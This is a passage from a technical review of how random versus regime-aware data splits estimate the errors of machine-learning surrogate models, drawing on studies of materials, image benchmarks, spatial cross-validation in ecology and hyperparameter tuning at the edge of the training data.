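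Witman and Schindler attribute the reversal to the models' inputs. The forest receives mostly properties of the elements and little about structure, while the graph network receives the whole crystal. The two models also trained on different data, which might account for some of the difference. A third data set, on the stiffness of about 10,000 materials, allows a fairer comparison because both types of model used it. Testing on unseen symmetries, rather than on randomly withheld crystals, raised the graph network's error by 9 per cent and the forest's by 18 per cent. This supports their explanation, although the effect is much smaller.

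The average of 149 meV for unseen elements understates the forest's errors. The errors for fluorine, hydrogen, oxygen and chlorine were 1,178, 959, 708 and 657 meV. If all four counted towards the average, the errors for the remaining elements would have to be implausibly low. Witman and Schindler left out elements that occur in fewer than 5 per cent of the materials, which keeps the average stable but probably removed at least some of these four.

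### Seven hundred held-out groups

The largest test of this kind gave a more encouraging result. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, trained models on three databases of simulated materials, with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries. In each test, they withheld every material that contained a given element, contained any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or had a given type of crystal symmetry. They excluded groups with fewer than 200 materials, which left more than 700 tests.

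The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements. The table shows the five models' average errors on a random split of one database, the Materials Project, and how they performed when the researchers withheld single elements.

| Model | Random-split error (eV per atom) | With one element withheld |
|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN, a graph network | 0.033 | Best on easier elements such as iron |
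| GMP, a network that uses electron density | 0.052 | Best on phosphorus, iodine and lithium |
| LLM-Prop, a language model that reads text descriptions | 0.063 | Worst on most elements |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 0.078 | $R^2$ above 0.95 on 68% of elements |
| Random forest | 0.090 | Best or second best on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen |

ALIGNN reached an $R^2$ above 0.95 on 85 per cent of the withheld elements, although its training data contained no bonds between those elements and any others. This is impressive, but its $R^2$ on a random split was 0.996, which leaves 0.4 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 5 per cent at 0.95. If the two test sets vary equally, an element can therefore pass the 0.95 threshold with a typical error about 3.5 times that on the random split.

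Models with lower random-split error generally passed the threshold on more elements, so the random split predicted performance reasonably well for the average element but poorly for the hardest ones. The random forest came last on the random split but was one of the two best models on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Tree models also matched or beat the neural networks in most tests that withheld a whole row of the periodic table.

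Generalizing to new crystal symmetries was much easier. ALIGNN's $R^2$ was above 0.95 for every withheld space group, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the random split. Li and colleagues point out that a slight distortion can change a cubic crystal's symmetry, so the training set still contains close structural relatives after all the cubic crystals are removed. Witman and Schindler's forest did badly on new symmetries, but its inputs contained little structural information.

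### Why hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen are hard

All the models predicted formation energies that were too high for compounds of hydrogen and fluorine, and the three neural networks tended to do the same for oxygen. ALIGNN's predictions still had a correlation with the true values of 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. A chemist could therefore use them to rank candidates, or correct them with a straight line fitted to a few known compounds, even though the $R^2$ for hydrogen was negative.

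A shortage of training data doesn't explain the pattern, since the rank correlation between training-set size and accuracy across elements was only −0.2. Li and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's errors and measured which inputs it relied on. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the corrections came mainly from chemical composition rather than crystal structure. These elements seem to bond in ways that don't appear in data on the other elements, which resembles the missing mechanisms behind some of the failures in fluid flow and weather.

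Good results on other elements depend on how a model represents the elements. Most of the models receive properties such as an element's position in the periodic table, so an unseen element can lie between familiar ones. The language model receives only the element's symbol, which may explain its poor results. Even a small data set can be enough with suitable inputs. On about 1,200 structures of the six neighbouring elements from chromium to copper, XGBoost's $R^2$ for a withheld element was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

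A random split can hide the value of using chemical properties as inputs. Durdy and colleagues found that random numbers worked about as well as chemical properties on most of their random-split tasks, with band gaps the main exception. Random numbers contain no information about which elements are alike, so they would probably do much worse when an element is missing from training.

### Most of the groups were inside the training support

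Li and colleagues then checked whether the withheld materials were outside the training support. They defined the support by the model's inputs or its internal description of each material, rather than by a single attribute such as the element. For ALIGNN, this description is a list of numbers that the network computes from the crystal. They compressed the lists to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together, and estimated how densely the training materials covered the area around each withheld material. They counted withheld materials in areas of very low density as outside the support.

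| Withheld materials | Share inside the training support |
|---|---|
| Compounds of magnesium | 76% |
| Any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Compounds of five or more elements | 92% |
| Compounds of oxygen | 13% |
| Compounds of hydrogen | 13% |

Among the oxygen compounds, accuracy followed the same division, with $R^2$ above 0.9 for the few inside the support and close to 0 for the rest. Other researchers had presented success on materials with five or more elements as an ability that emerges only in large models, but Li and colleagues regard that test as one of interpolation because 92 per cent of those materials lie inside the support.

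The method can place dissimilar materials side by side because it compresses many dimensions to two. It would also place an unseen element's compounds inside the support if the network wrongly treated that element as a familiar one. Li and colleagues found that average error fell as density rose, but that density poorly predicted the error on any one material.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared fifty trained classifiers on each of four sets of radar images. Classifiers that placed more test images near their training data tended to be more accurate in only one set, where the correlation was only about 0.3. The study compares models rather than individual test cases, so it doesn't contradict the materials result, but it suggests that closeness in a learned representation is not a general substitute for measuring the error.

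### When more data made predictions worse

Larger training sets helped only when the test materials lay inside the support of the training data. For compounds of five or more elements, ALIGNN's error fell steadily as the training set grew, and was lower than its error on a random test set. For fluorine compounds, going from 100 to 100,000 training materials made the predictions worse. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, the error rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to one million materials, while the error on a random test set kept falling.

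With 1 per cent of the available training data, the network's errors on hydrogen were centred on zero, but with more data they shifted upwards, so the network became more consistently wrong. Longer training had a similar effect. When the researchers withheld fluorine, XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for about twenty rounds of training and then rose, while its error on familiar compounds kept falling. Developers who use a random validation set to decide when to stop would therefore train for too long to get the best predictions on fluorine compounds.

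The version published in 2025 keeps these conclusions. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022), an overlapping team, had found that models trained on the 2018 Materials Project could be far less accurate on compounds added by 2021. Both results can hold if many of the newer compounds lie outside the region covered by the older data, even though most of the groups withheld by element or symmetry lie within the region covered by their training data.

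### Reactor steels that scored better than a random split

A study of ageing steels shows that a withheld group can be easier to predict than a random sample. The University of Sheffield's *Layered holdout validation for predicting material degradation in nuclear applications* describes work that Samuel Eka, a doctoral researcher at Manchester, presented in July 2026. Eka trained twelve types of model on measurements of reactor steels after long exposure to heat. Most were more than 90 per cent accurate on random splits.

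Eka then withheld groups of specimens at three levels. Accuracy dropped significantly when the group was all specimens of one alloy grade. It recovered, and sometimes exceeded the random-split figure, when the group was a subset of specimens from one structural component, or only those cut in a particular direction from one component and grade.

The university's account suggests that diverse, relevant training data can improve generalisation even with deliberate gaps, but the results have a simpler explanation. The third group is so narrow that specimens of the same grade, cut in other directions, probably stay in training, which gives the model similar examples to learn from. A narrow group may also contain fewer difficult cases than a random sample of all the steels, which would make the test easier without any improvement in the model. The account gives no error figures for the separate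 levels, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

Eka's models predicted ductility, or how far the steel stretches before it breaks, much less accurately than the other properties. The source data lacked many of the variables that control ductility, and splitting the data differently cannot supply them.

### Images, text, molecules and tables

The best-known general collection of such tests is WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. It has ten data sets, each with a realistic difference between the training and test data. In one, classifiers train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and are scored on images from 2016 to 2018, using their accuracy in the region where they do worst. In others, classifiers have to recognise animals photographed by new cameras or find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. In a text task, they have to detect toxic comments, and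 are scored separately on comments that mention different demographic groups. In a chemistry task, networks that treat molecules as graphs are tested on molecules whose core structures are missing from the training data.

With standard training, accuracy on the tumour slides fell from about 93 per cent at the training hospitals to 70 per cent at the new one. On the molecules, average precision, a score that is higher when true positives are ranked first, fell from about 34 to 27 per cent.

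Two later collections contain tabular data, which is closer to what engineering surrogates use. TableShift, by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), has fifteen yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as health, finance and education, each with its own shift between training and test data. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were generally more accurate on shifted data too. Training methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap between the two accuracies, but they also lowered accuracy on familiar data. The size of the gap was closely related to how much the proportion of "yes" answers changed between the familiar and shifted data.

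TabReD, by Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), uses eight industry data sets in which models train on earlier rows and predict later ones. Methods ranked differently on these splits than on random ones. Boosted trees and simple neural networks did best, while several more elaborate methods lost their advantage.

### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence that model rankings carry over to shifted data comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, which maps 50 per cent to 0, 84 per cent to 1 and 98 per cent to 2. The models then often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives the $R^2$ of the line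 for four comparisons.

| Change between training and test | Models | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, collected again in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| New wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on other images | 66 | 0.881 |
| New wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

More training data, longer training and different settings usually moved a model along the line rather than off it. Even when the line is straight, all the models can lose accuracy while keeping their order. A random split may therefore pick the right model but give a badly misleading estimate of its error.

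A high $R^2$ can also hide changes in ranking among the best models, because the line includes models of very different quality. Suppose $R^2$ is 0.95, the scatter around the line is normally distributed, and two models' scores on familiar data differ by a tenth of the standard deviation across all models. The model with the higher score has only a 62 per cent chance of also doing better on the shifted data. If the scores differ by a full standard deviation, the chance is over 99 per cent. This may partly explain why TableShift found a clear trend while TabReD found changes in ranking.

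Developers may be able to check for a line without knowing the true answers. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that where accuracy follows a line, so does agreement, the share of cases on which two neural networks give the same prediction. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* shows the same pattern in much simpler linear classifiers. These results concern classification, so they don't establish that the method would work for a surrogate that predicts a number.

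### The exceptions

Miller and colleagues found that the linear relationship was weak or absent in some cases, including the tumour slides and images with certain kinds of added noise. The same was true of the wildlife data when the familiar photographs were split differently into training and test sets. Camera traps often take several pictures of the same animal, so near-copies on both sides of the split may explain the wildlife result.

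Higher accuracy on familiar data sometimes goes with lower accuracy on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues took ten networks already trained on the tumour slides and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For most of the ten networks, the versions with higher accuracy at the training hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers pooled all ten networks and kept only the longest training runs, which they argue is why earlier studies missed it. They also found negative relationships on four of five further data sets, one of which involved sorting research abstracts from a later period into 172 subjects.

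The cause is a feature that improves predictions on familiar data and worsens them elsewhere. Suppose that 95 per cent of the birds in the training photographs appear against their own habitat, water birds against water and land birds against land, and that a set of new photographs reverses these proportions. A model that uses only the background is right 95 per cent of the time on familiar photographs and 5 per cent on the new ones. A model that uses only the bird's shape might be right 85 per cent of the time on both. Relying more on the background therefore raises a model's random-split score and lowers its score on the new photographs.

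A strong positive trend across all test cases can also hide a negative trend in a large share of them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per data set and used an optimisation method to search for groups of test cases on which the usual relationship reverses. The table gives the largest group they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

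| Data set | Share of the withheld test cases |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 47% |
| Tumour slides, by hospital | 27% and 41% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 25% |
| Drawn sketches of objects | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.86 over all patients and −0.60 over the selected 77 per cent. The signs can differ because large differences in accuracy between models on the remaining patients can outweigh small, opposite differences on the selected ones. If one model is 2 percentage points less accurate than another on 77 per cent of patients and 20 points more accurate on the rest, it is about 3 points more accurate overall.

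Such a search is designed to find low correlations and will tend to find them, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlations on models not used in the selection. The trend remained positive in randomly chosen groups and was only weakly positive among the cases misclassified most often. The X-ray group also had a recognisable medical feature, because models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. Still, most developers could not have named these groups in advance, and the sketch results show that large ones do not always exist. The preprint said the positive trend was "often" an artefact of pooling, while the published version says only that it can be.

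A few broken models can also create a false linear trend. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) examines tables converted into the numerical representations that language models use for text, and warns that classifiers trained on them can collapse and give every row the same answer. If half the models have collapsed and score badly everywhere, while the rest score well everywhere, a line fitted through the two clusters will have a high $R^2$ even if the working models show no trend.

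### When a random-split ranking carries over

Teney and colleagues cite Mania and Sra's explanation for why the straight lines appear, which requires two conditions. Each test case must be about as likely to occur in the new data as in the familiar data, and a more accurate model must rarely fail on a case that a less accurate one gets right.

New photographs collected in the same way as the originals meet the first condition, and the materials withheld by symmetry probably come close, since closely related materials remain in the training set. The rankings carried over in both cases. A wind speed above the highest training value does not meet the condition at all, so good rank correlations on image benchmarks are weak evidence about surrogates outside their training range.

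The second condition is likely to fail when the candidate models extrapolate in different ways. The random forest did better on hydrogen than networks that were otherwise more accurate, and simple neural networks overtook the ensemble at the edge of the wind-turbine data. Similar networks trained on the same inputs are more likely to keep the same ranking, unless some rely more than others on a feature that stops being useful.

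Even where both conditions roughly hold, a random split is more useful for rejecting poor models than for choosing between good ones. A developer can reasonably use it to drop a model with three times the error of the others if the new cases resemble the training data. To choose between models whose random-split errors differ by a few per cent, the developer needs test cases from the regime where the surrogate will be used.

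## When does a regime-aware split give the wrong answer?

A regime-aware split can understate a surrogate's accuracy if the withheld conditions are farther from the training data than those in which people will use the surrogate. With many inputs, almost every case may count as outside the training data. The withheld conditions may also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to their distance from the training data. Developers can choose regimes that favour their own model.

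### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ecologists have argued about the first problem for years. They measure something like forest biomass at scattered sites, train a model on satellite and climate data, and use it to map the places they didn't measure. Nearby places tend to be alike, so a randomly chosen test site often closely resembles a training site. Spatial cross-validation, the geographical counterpart of a regime-aware split, avoids this by withholding whole blocks of land or by removing all training sites within some radius of each test site.

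Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, argued for withholding whole blocks of data, using 100 simulated landscapes. They trained a random forest on each landscape and took its error on the other 99 as the true error. Random splits underestimated this error, while withholding blocks came much closer. The estimates improved further when they dropped test sites whose environment had no counterpart in the training data. But they warned that a block may contain every example of some climate, so withholding it can force the model to extrapolate, which overstates its error if it will only be used to interpolate.

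In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. Their random forest predicted biomass in squares one kilometre wide, with an $R^2$ of 0.53 under random cross-validation but 0.14 when they withheld clusters of squares up to about 150 kilometres across. A model that received only the geographical coordinates did about as well, so the satellite and climate data seem to have given the model little information beyond each square's location.

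The reply came from Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. Their argument rests on sampling theory. Suppose a finished map has $N$ squares with errors $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$, and surveyors visit a new random sample $S$ of $n$ squares. Each square has a probability of $n/N$ of being in the sample, so the expected test score is

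$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\ell_i\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n}{N}\,\ell_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

This is exactly the average error of the map, however similar neighbouring squares are. Some test squares will lie next to training squares, but on average the same proportion of the whole map's squares do too. Likewise, if developers draw new conditions at random from the weather expected at a site and simulate them, the surrogate's average error on those conditions is an unbiased estimate of its average error in that weather. Withholding the strongest winds from training would generally overstate that error.

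Wadoux and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth. For each of three sampling patterns, they drew 500 training squares and repeated the draw 500 times.

| Pattern of training squares | Random cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | nearly unbiased | error too high |
| Random | nearly unbiased | error too high |
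| Clustered | error too low | error too high |

These results are compatible with those from Africa. The African forest plots form dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and both sides agree that random cross-validation is too optimistic for clustered data. The important factor is how far the squares on the map are from the plots. Ploton and colleagues published a map that shows the expected $R^2$ for each square based on its distance from the nearest plot. This map is more useful than either of their two overall scores.

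### Matching the distances expected in use

Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, proposed a way out of the dispute, which is to make the test distances resemble those expected in use. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted the method to large data sets. Let $G_{\text{use}}(r)$ be the share of intended conditions that have a training point within distance $r$. Let $G_{\text{test}}(r)$ be the share of test cases that have one within $r$ after the developers have withheld the test data. The mismatch is the area between the two curves:

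$$W = \int_0^\infty \left|G_{\text{test}}(r) - G_{\text{use}}(r)\right|\,dr$$

The software groups the training points into clusters of various sizes, assigns the clusters to test sets, and keeps the arrangement with the lowest $W$. If the training points are not clustered relative to the intended conditions, it returns an ordinary random split.

Suppose developers have simulated a turbine at 4, 5, 6, 7, 12, 13, 14 and 15 metres per second, and a designer needs predictions at 8, 9, 10 and 11. Those four speeds are 1, 2, 2 and 1 metres per second from the nearest training speed. The developers can cross-validate by withholding one, two or four neighbouring speeds at a time. To see how this choice affects the score, assume that the error is 2 per cent for each metre per second from the nearest training speed. The true error at the designer's four speeds then averages 3 per cent.

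| Speeds withheld at a time | Distance to remaining training data | $W$ | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | always 1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Two | half 1, half 2 | 0 | 3% |
| Four | 5 to 8 | 5 | 13% |

Withholding pairs gives the right answer, while withholding half the range overstates the error more than fourfold. But withholding pairs matches only the distance to the training data, not the direction. When the developers withhold 4 and 5, the surrogate has to extrapolate below 6, whereas the designer only needs it to interpolate. The developers could avoid this by withholding only the inner pairs, 6 and 7 or 12 and 13, whose distances still match.

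In a simulation based on the climate of the Iberian Peninsula, the matched splits of Linnenbrink and colleagues gave reasonably reliable estimates for every sampling pattern, from regular to strongly clustered. Depending on the error measure, $W$ accounted for 60 to 73 per cent of the variation in how far the estimates were from the truth. In a second simulation, of biomass across Europe, $W$ accounted for only 28 per cent, and the matched estimates were too optimistic for strongly clustered data. Geographical distance evidently measures only part of what makes a prediction hard.

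Developers can also keep the test cases they have and change how much each one counts, as Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, suggest. If $p_c$ is the share of intended conditions in distance class $c$, and $\bar{\ell}_c$ is the average test error in that class, the estimated error in use is

$$\hat{R} = \sum_c p_c\,\bar{\ell}_c$$

In the wind example, the errors are 2 per cent at a distance of 1 and 4 per cent at a distance of 2. If three quarters of the designer's conditions were at a distance of 2, the same tests would give an estimate of 3.5 per cent.

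Neither method works when predictions are farther from the training data than any split of the data can reproduce. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment and added a case in which the model had to predict a region without any training sites. Even the spatial and matched splits underestimated the errors there. A regime-aware split can therefore also be too optimistic if people use the surrogate much farther from its training data than the developers tested it. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer recommend applying a score only to predictions whose inputs are at least as similar to the training data as the test cases were. With that restriction, the estimates in their experiment were closer to the true errors.

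### Inside and outside in many dimensions

Some regime-aware splits label test cases as inside or outside the convex hull of the training data. As Balestriero and colleagues argue, this label loses its meaning when the surrogate has many input variables, because nearly every new case falls outside the hull.

A short geometric argument explains why. Suppose $N$ training points and one new point are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. For each training point, draw a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the centre to that point. Together, these smaller balls cover the whole hull. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball and so at most $1/2^d$ of its volume, which gives

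$$P(\text{new point inside the hull}) \leq \frac{N}{2^d}$$

With 1,000 training points, the bound is uninformative in two dimensions and 0.1 per cent in 20. In 100 dimensions, even a trillion training points would give a probability below one in a quintillion. The fusion capsules of Liu and colleagues have 20 inputs, so nearly all the designs in their random test set were probably outside the hull of the 1,000 training designs too.

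Engineers often vary only a few physical quantities. If the developers changed only the inflow speed, they can label each simulated flow by its speed, even though the flow may consist of thousands of numbers. They should not compute the convex hull of the full flow fields, because Balestriero and colleagues found that even data lying along a single curve need exponentially many points before the hull is likely to contain a new one, if the curve bends through many dimensions.

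Another reply is to measure closeness in a learned representation, as Li and colleagues did with materials. The hull still isn't a useful test unless the representation consists of very few numbers. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained image-recognition network that describes each picture with 512 numbers, and measured the share of test pictures that lay inside the hull of the training pictures on three data sets. The share was 90 to 95 per cent with 10 of the 512 numbers, 21 to 52 per cent with 20, and at most 14 per cent with 30.

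Compressing the representation to two dimensions makes a hull usable again but can mislead. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but in two dimensions many appeared to lie among the rest. Li and colleagues used UMAP, which was not one of the eight methods but may have the same problem.

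Developers can use distance or local density instead of the hull, but only if the errors turn out to vary with the chosen measure. Balestriero and colleagues point out that image classifiers work well on pictures that are almost all outside the hull, so being outside it doesn't necessarily mean larger errors.

### Distance or difficulty?

A surrogate may do badly in a withheld regime because the regime is hard to predict even with plenty of training data. The output may be noisier there, or the physics more complicated. Brenning and Suesse give an example from a map of nitrogen dioxide, a traffic pollutant, in Germany. Half of the 503 measuring stations are in the most densely populated 2 per cent of the country, yet the residuals of a linear model had three times as much variance in cities as in the countryside.

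Random and spatial cross-validation both gave the cities too much weight for a map that is mostly countryside. When Brenning and Suesse weighted the errors by population density and other conditions as well as distance, the estimated error fell by 15 to 35 per cent. They had no complete map of the true values to check this against, but in simulations with known true values, this weighting was nearly unbiased. Weighting by distance alone failed in the simulations when the sampling favoured certain conditions. However, so few stations represent the countryside that the weighted estimate was only as precise as one from 63 equally weighted stations.

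For a surrogate, a direct way to separate distance from difficulty is to train a second model with the regime included and score both models on the same cases:

1. Divide the simulations in the regime into two parts, keeping related runs together.
2. Train one model without the regime and test it on the first part.
3. Train a second model with the second part included, leaving out as many ordinary simulations as this adds. Test it on the same first part.

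Call the two errors $E_{\text{out}}$ and $E_{\text{in}}$, and let $E_{\text{ord}}$ be the first model's error on new cases in ordinary conditions. Then

$$E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{ord}} = (E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}) + (E_{\text{in}} - E_{\text{ord}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the missing training data, and the second is the extra difficulty of the regime. Suppose the error is 3 per cent in ordinary conditions and 12 per cent in the withheld regime, a gap of nine percentage points. If the second model's error in that regime is 4 per cent, missing data account for eight of those points, and a few more simulations should help a great deal. If the second model's error is 9 per cent, missing data account for only three points, and the developers may need better inputs or a different kind of model. In both cases, a designer who uses the first model in that regime should expect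 an error of 12 per cent.

The cyclone experiment with FourCastNet used this control, since every version of the model forecast the same storms. Ploton and colleagues used a similar one, scoring the same 1,000 test squares repeatedly while removing training data from a growing circle around each. The $R^2$ fell from 0.50 with nothing removed to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 kilometres away, and to almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. The difficulty of the test squares cannot explain the drop, because the squares did not change.

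Removing training points near each test point also shrinks the training set, which could raise the error by itself. *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation* (2020) checked for this in predictions of how easily water passes through soil. Removing nearby points clearly raised the error, while removing points at random made almost no difference.

FLOATBench does not include the control, but its public data allow a rough version. The surrogates from the random split trained on some runs at the lowest and highest wind speeds, so one could score them on the runs at those speeds that are in both test sets. These surrogates also trained on the same gust records as those test runs, so their error would be too low and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of missing data.

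### Who chooses the regime?

Wadoux and colleagues call spatial cross-validation "highly subjective" because the result depends on how the developers draw the blocks or set the radius. The choice of split can matter a lot. Catania and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same network-traffic data under four splits, with equal numbers of training and test rows. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on malicious and normal traffic) was 0.91 when the test set was made up of random rows, 0.85 for whole recordings, 0.82 for clusters and 0.75 for unusually dissimilar rows. In *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), the estimated error also changed with the settings of each spatial method, and could be above or below the true error.

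A developer who chooses which regime to withhold can easily make a model look better than it is. They can withhold a regime in which little changes, or try several and publish the one where their preferred model wins. If two models are equally good and chance decides the winner in each of five independent regimes, the preferred model has a $1 - (1/2)^5$, or 97 per cent, probability of winning at least once.

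The best protection is to choose the regimes from the intended use before training any model, as Zhang did by setting aside one surfactant in the droplet experiments. Distance matching also helps, because anyone can recompute $W$ and see whether another split would have matched the stated use better, but the developers still decide what use to state and how to measure distance. Where no single setting is clearly right, they can show the error for a range of settings, as Ploton and colleagues did with their circles.

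A regime-aware split may also contain thousands of test rows but only a few regimes. Suppose a surrogate's errors in three withheld regimes are 5, 8 and 14 per cent. The average is 9 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the average over all such regimes is

$$9 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{4.58}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 9 \pm 11.4$$

Here 4.58 is the standard deviation of the three errors and 4.30 is the multiplier for a sample of three. The interval runs from below zero to about 20 per cent, so the test provides very little information about a fourth regime. The formula also assumes that the three regimes are a random sample of possible regimes, which is rarely true when developers pick them by hand.

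A narrower claim needs less evidence. A designer who only wants to know the error in strong winds needs enough independent simulations in strong winds, but doesn't need to sample other regimes. For a claim about new groups in general, the spread between groups is also informative. Roberts and colleagues modelled which places 43 elk in Canada chose to visit. Performance looked outstanding when they withheld random positions, but when they withheld whole animals it was lower on average and varied much more between test sets. That variation gives a better idea of how far the model might be wrong about an elk that wasn't in its training data.

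## How should the two splits be used to choose, report and deploy a model?

Developers should choose a surrogate's settings partly by its error at the edge of the training data, and reserve a regime beyond that edge for the final test. They should report the error in that regime alongside the interior error from a random split. Once the surrogate is in use, automatic checks can flag inputs far from its training data, but they miss some large errors.

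### How tuning affects extrapolation

Developers fix a surrogate's hyperparameters, such as the depth of a decision tree or the length scale of a Gaussian process, before training. If they compare these settings on a randomly drawn validation set, they choose the ones that are most accurate within the range of the training data. A regime-aware test at the end can reveal that the chosen model extrapolates badly, but by then they may have discarded a version that extrapolates well.

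For example, a Gaussian process with a short length scale and one with a much longer length scale can both fit $y = x^2$ closely between training points, so a random validation set hardly distinguishes them. Only the one with the longer length scale can follow the curve well past the edge of the training data.

In *Beyond Limits*, Garcia and Naets (2025) present leave-boundary-out, a method that withholds points at the boundary of the training data and uses them to choose the hyperparameters. It relies on the fact that changing the hyperparameters affects the error more outside the training data than inside.

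They tested the method on synthetic problems and then on four real cases from mechanical, process and materials engineering. Compared with an ordinary split, it consistently improved extrapolation but made interpolation worse, so a designer who mostly needs predictions inside the data should not use it alone. The method also helped models that predict from similarity to nearby training points, such as Gaussian processes, come closer to the extrapolation accuracy of models that search for an overall trend.

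The models chosen this way were usually simpler than those chosen with an ordinary split, but picking the simplest model is not a reliable rule. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) compares several ways of choosing a model with the choice that would have been best in deployment. On the Hydrophobic Core data set, picking the model with the fewest parameters worked better than using the validation error, but both rules picked networks of the same width, and the best network was wider. Measuring the error at the edge is safer than assuming that a small model will extrapolate well.

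### Tuning on an inner edge

Developers need a rule to decide which points belong to the boundary. In *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) match the rule to the kind of extrapolation they want to test. A tokamak is a fusion device that holds hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field, and the energy confinement time measures how well the plasma keeps its heat. Designers want to predict this time for reactors with larger currents, heating powers or dimensions than those in the data.

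Wang and colleagues used 7,546 measurements from 18 machines, with nine inputs such as current, magnetic field and size. They fitted the traditional formula, a power law that raises each input to a fixed power, and then trained a small neural network to predict only the correction to it. One hyperparameter sets how strongly training penalises large corrections.

For the test on high plasma currents, they first withheld the top tenth of the whole database by current. From the training data that remained, they then withheld the top tenth by current as an "inner edge". They trained each candidate on the rest and chose the one with the lowest score:

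$$\text{score} = E_{\text{val}} + 0.5\,E_{\text{edge}} + \max\left(0,\; E_{\text{edge}} - E_{\text{edge}}^{\text{PL}}\right)$$

Here $E_{\text{val}}$ is the error on random validation data, $E_{\text{edge}}$ is the error on the inner edge, and $E_{\text{edge}}^{\text{PL}}$ is the power law's error there. The last term penalises a correction that increases the power law's error at the edge.

Suppose the power law's error at the edge is 0.20. Candidate A has errors of 0.10 on the validation data and 0.30 at the edge, while candidate B has 0.12 and 0.18. Random validation alone would select A. The scores are $0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.35$ for A and $0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21$ for B, so this rule selects B.

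### The nested procedure, step by step

The same idea works for the earlier grid of 180 turbine runs, where six wind speeds and five wave heights form 30 cells with six runs in each. Suppose the designer is most concerned about strong winds.

1. Withhold all five cells at 24 metres per second as the outer regime, and do not look at their results until step 6.
2. Nine of the remaining 25 cells have neighbours on every side. Set aside five of these at random, with all their runs, to measure the interior error.
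3. From the other 20 cells, withhold the five at 20 metres per second as the inner boundary and three more at random for validation.
4. Train every candidate on the remaining 12 cells. Choose one by its validation and inner-boundary errors, using weights chosen in advance.
5. Retrain the chosen candidate on all 20 cells from step 3.
6. Test it once on the five interior cells and once on the outer regime, and report both errors.
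7. Retrain it on all 180 runs for use.

A designer who is also concerned about high waves needs to repeat steps 1 to 6 with the greatest wave heights withheld. The procedure assumes that settings that work well for extrapolating from 16 to 20 metres per second will also work well from 20 to 24.

The outer regime should stay untouched during tuning, because tuning on it could make its error look much lower than the error in the next new regime. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning directly on the test set improved accuracy only mildly compared with the variation between data splits, and that model rankings barely changed when all the models had this advantage. However, the same settings were often the best on both the validation set and the test set in those experiments, which is less likely when the test set lies outside the training data.

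### Withholding whole batches from a crystalliser

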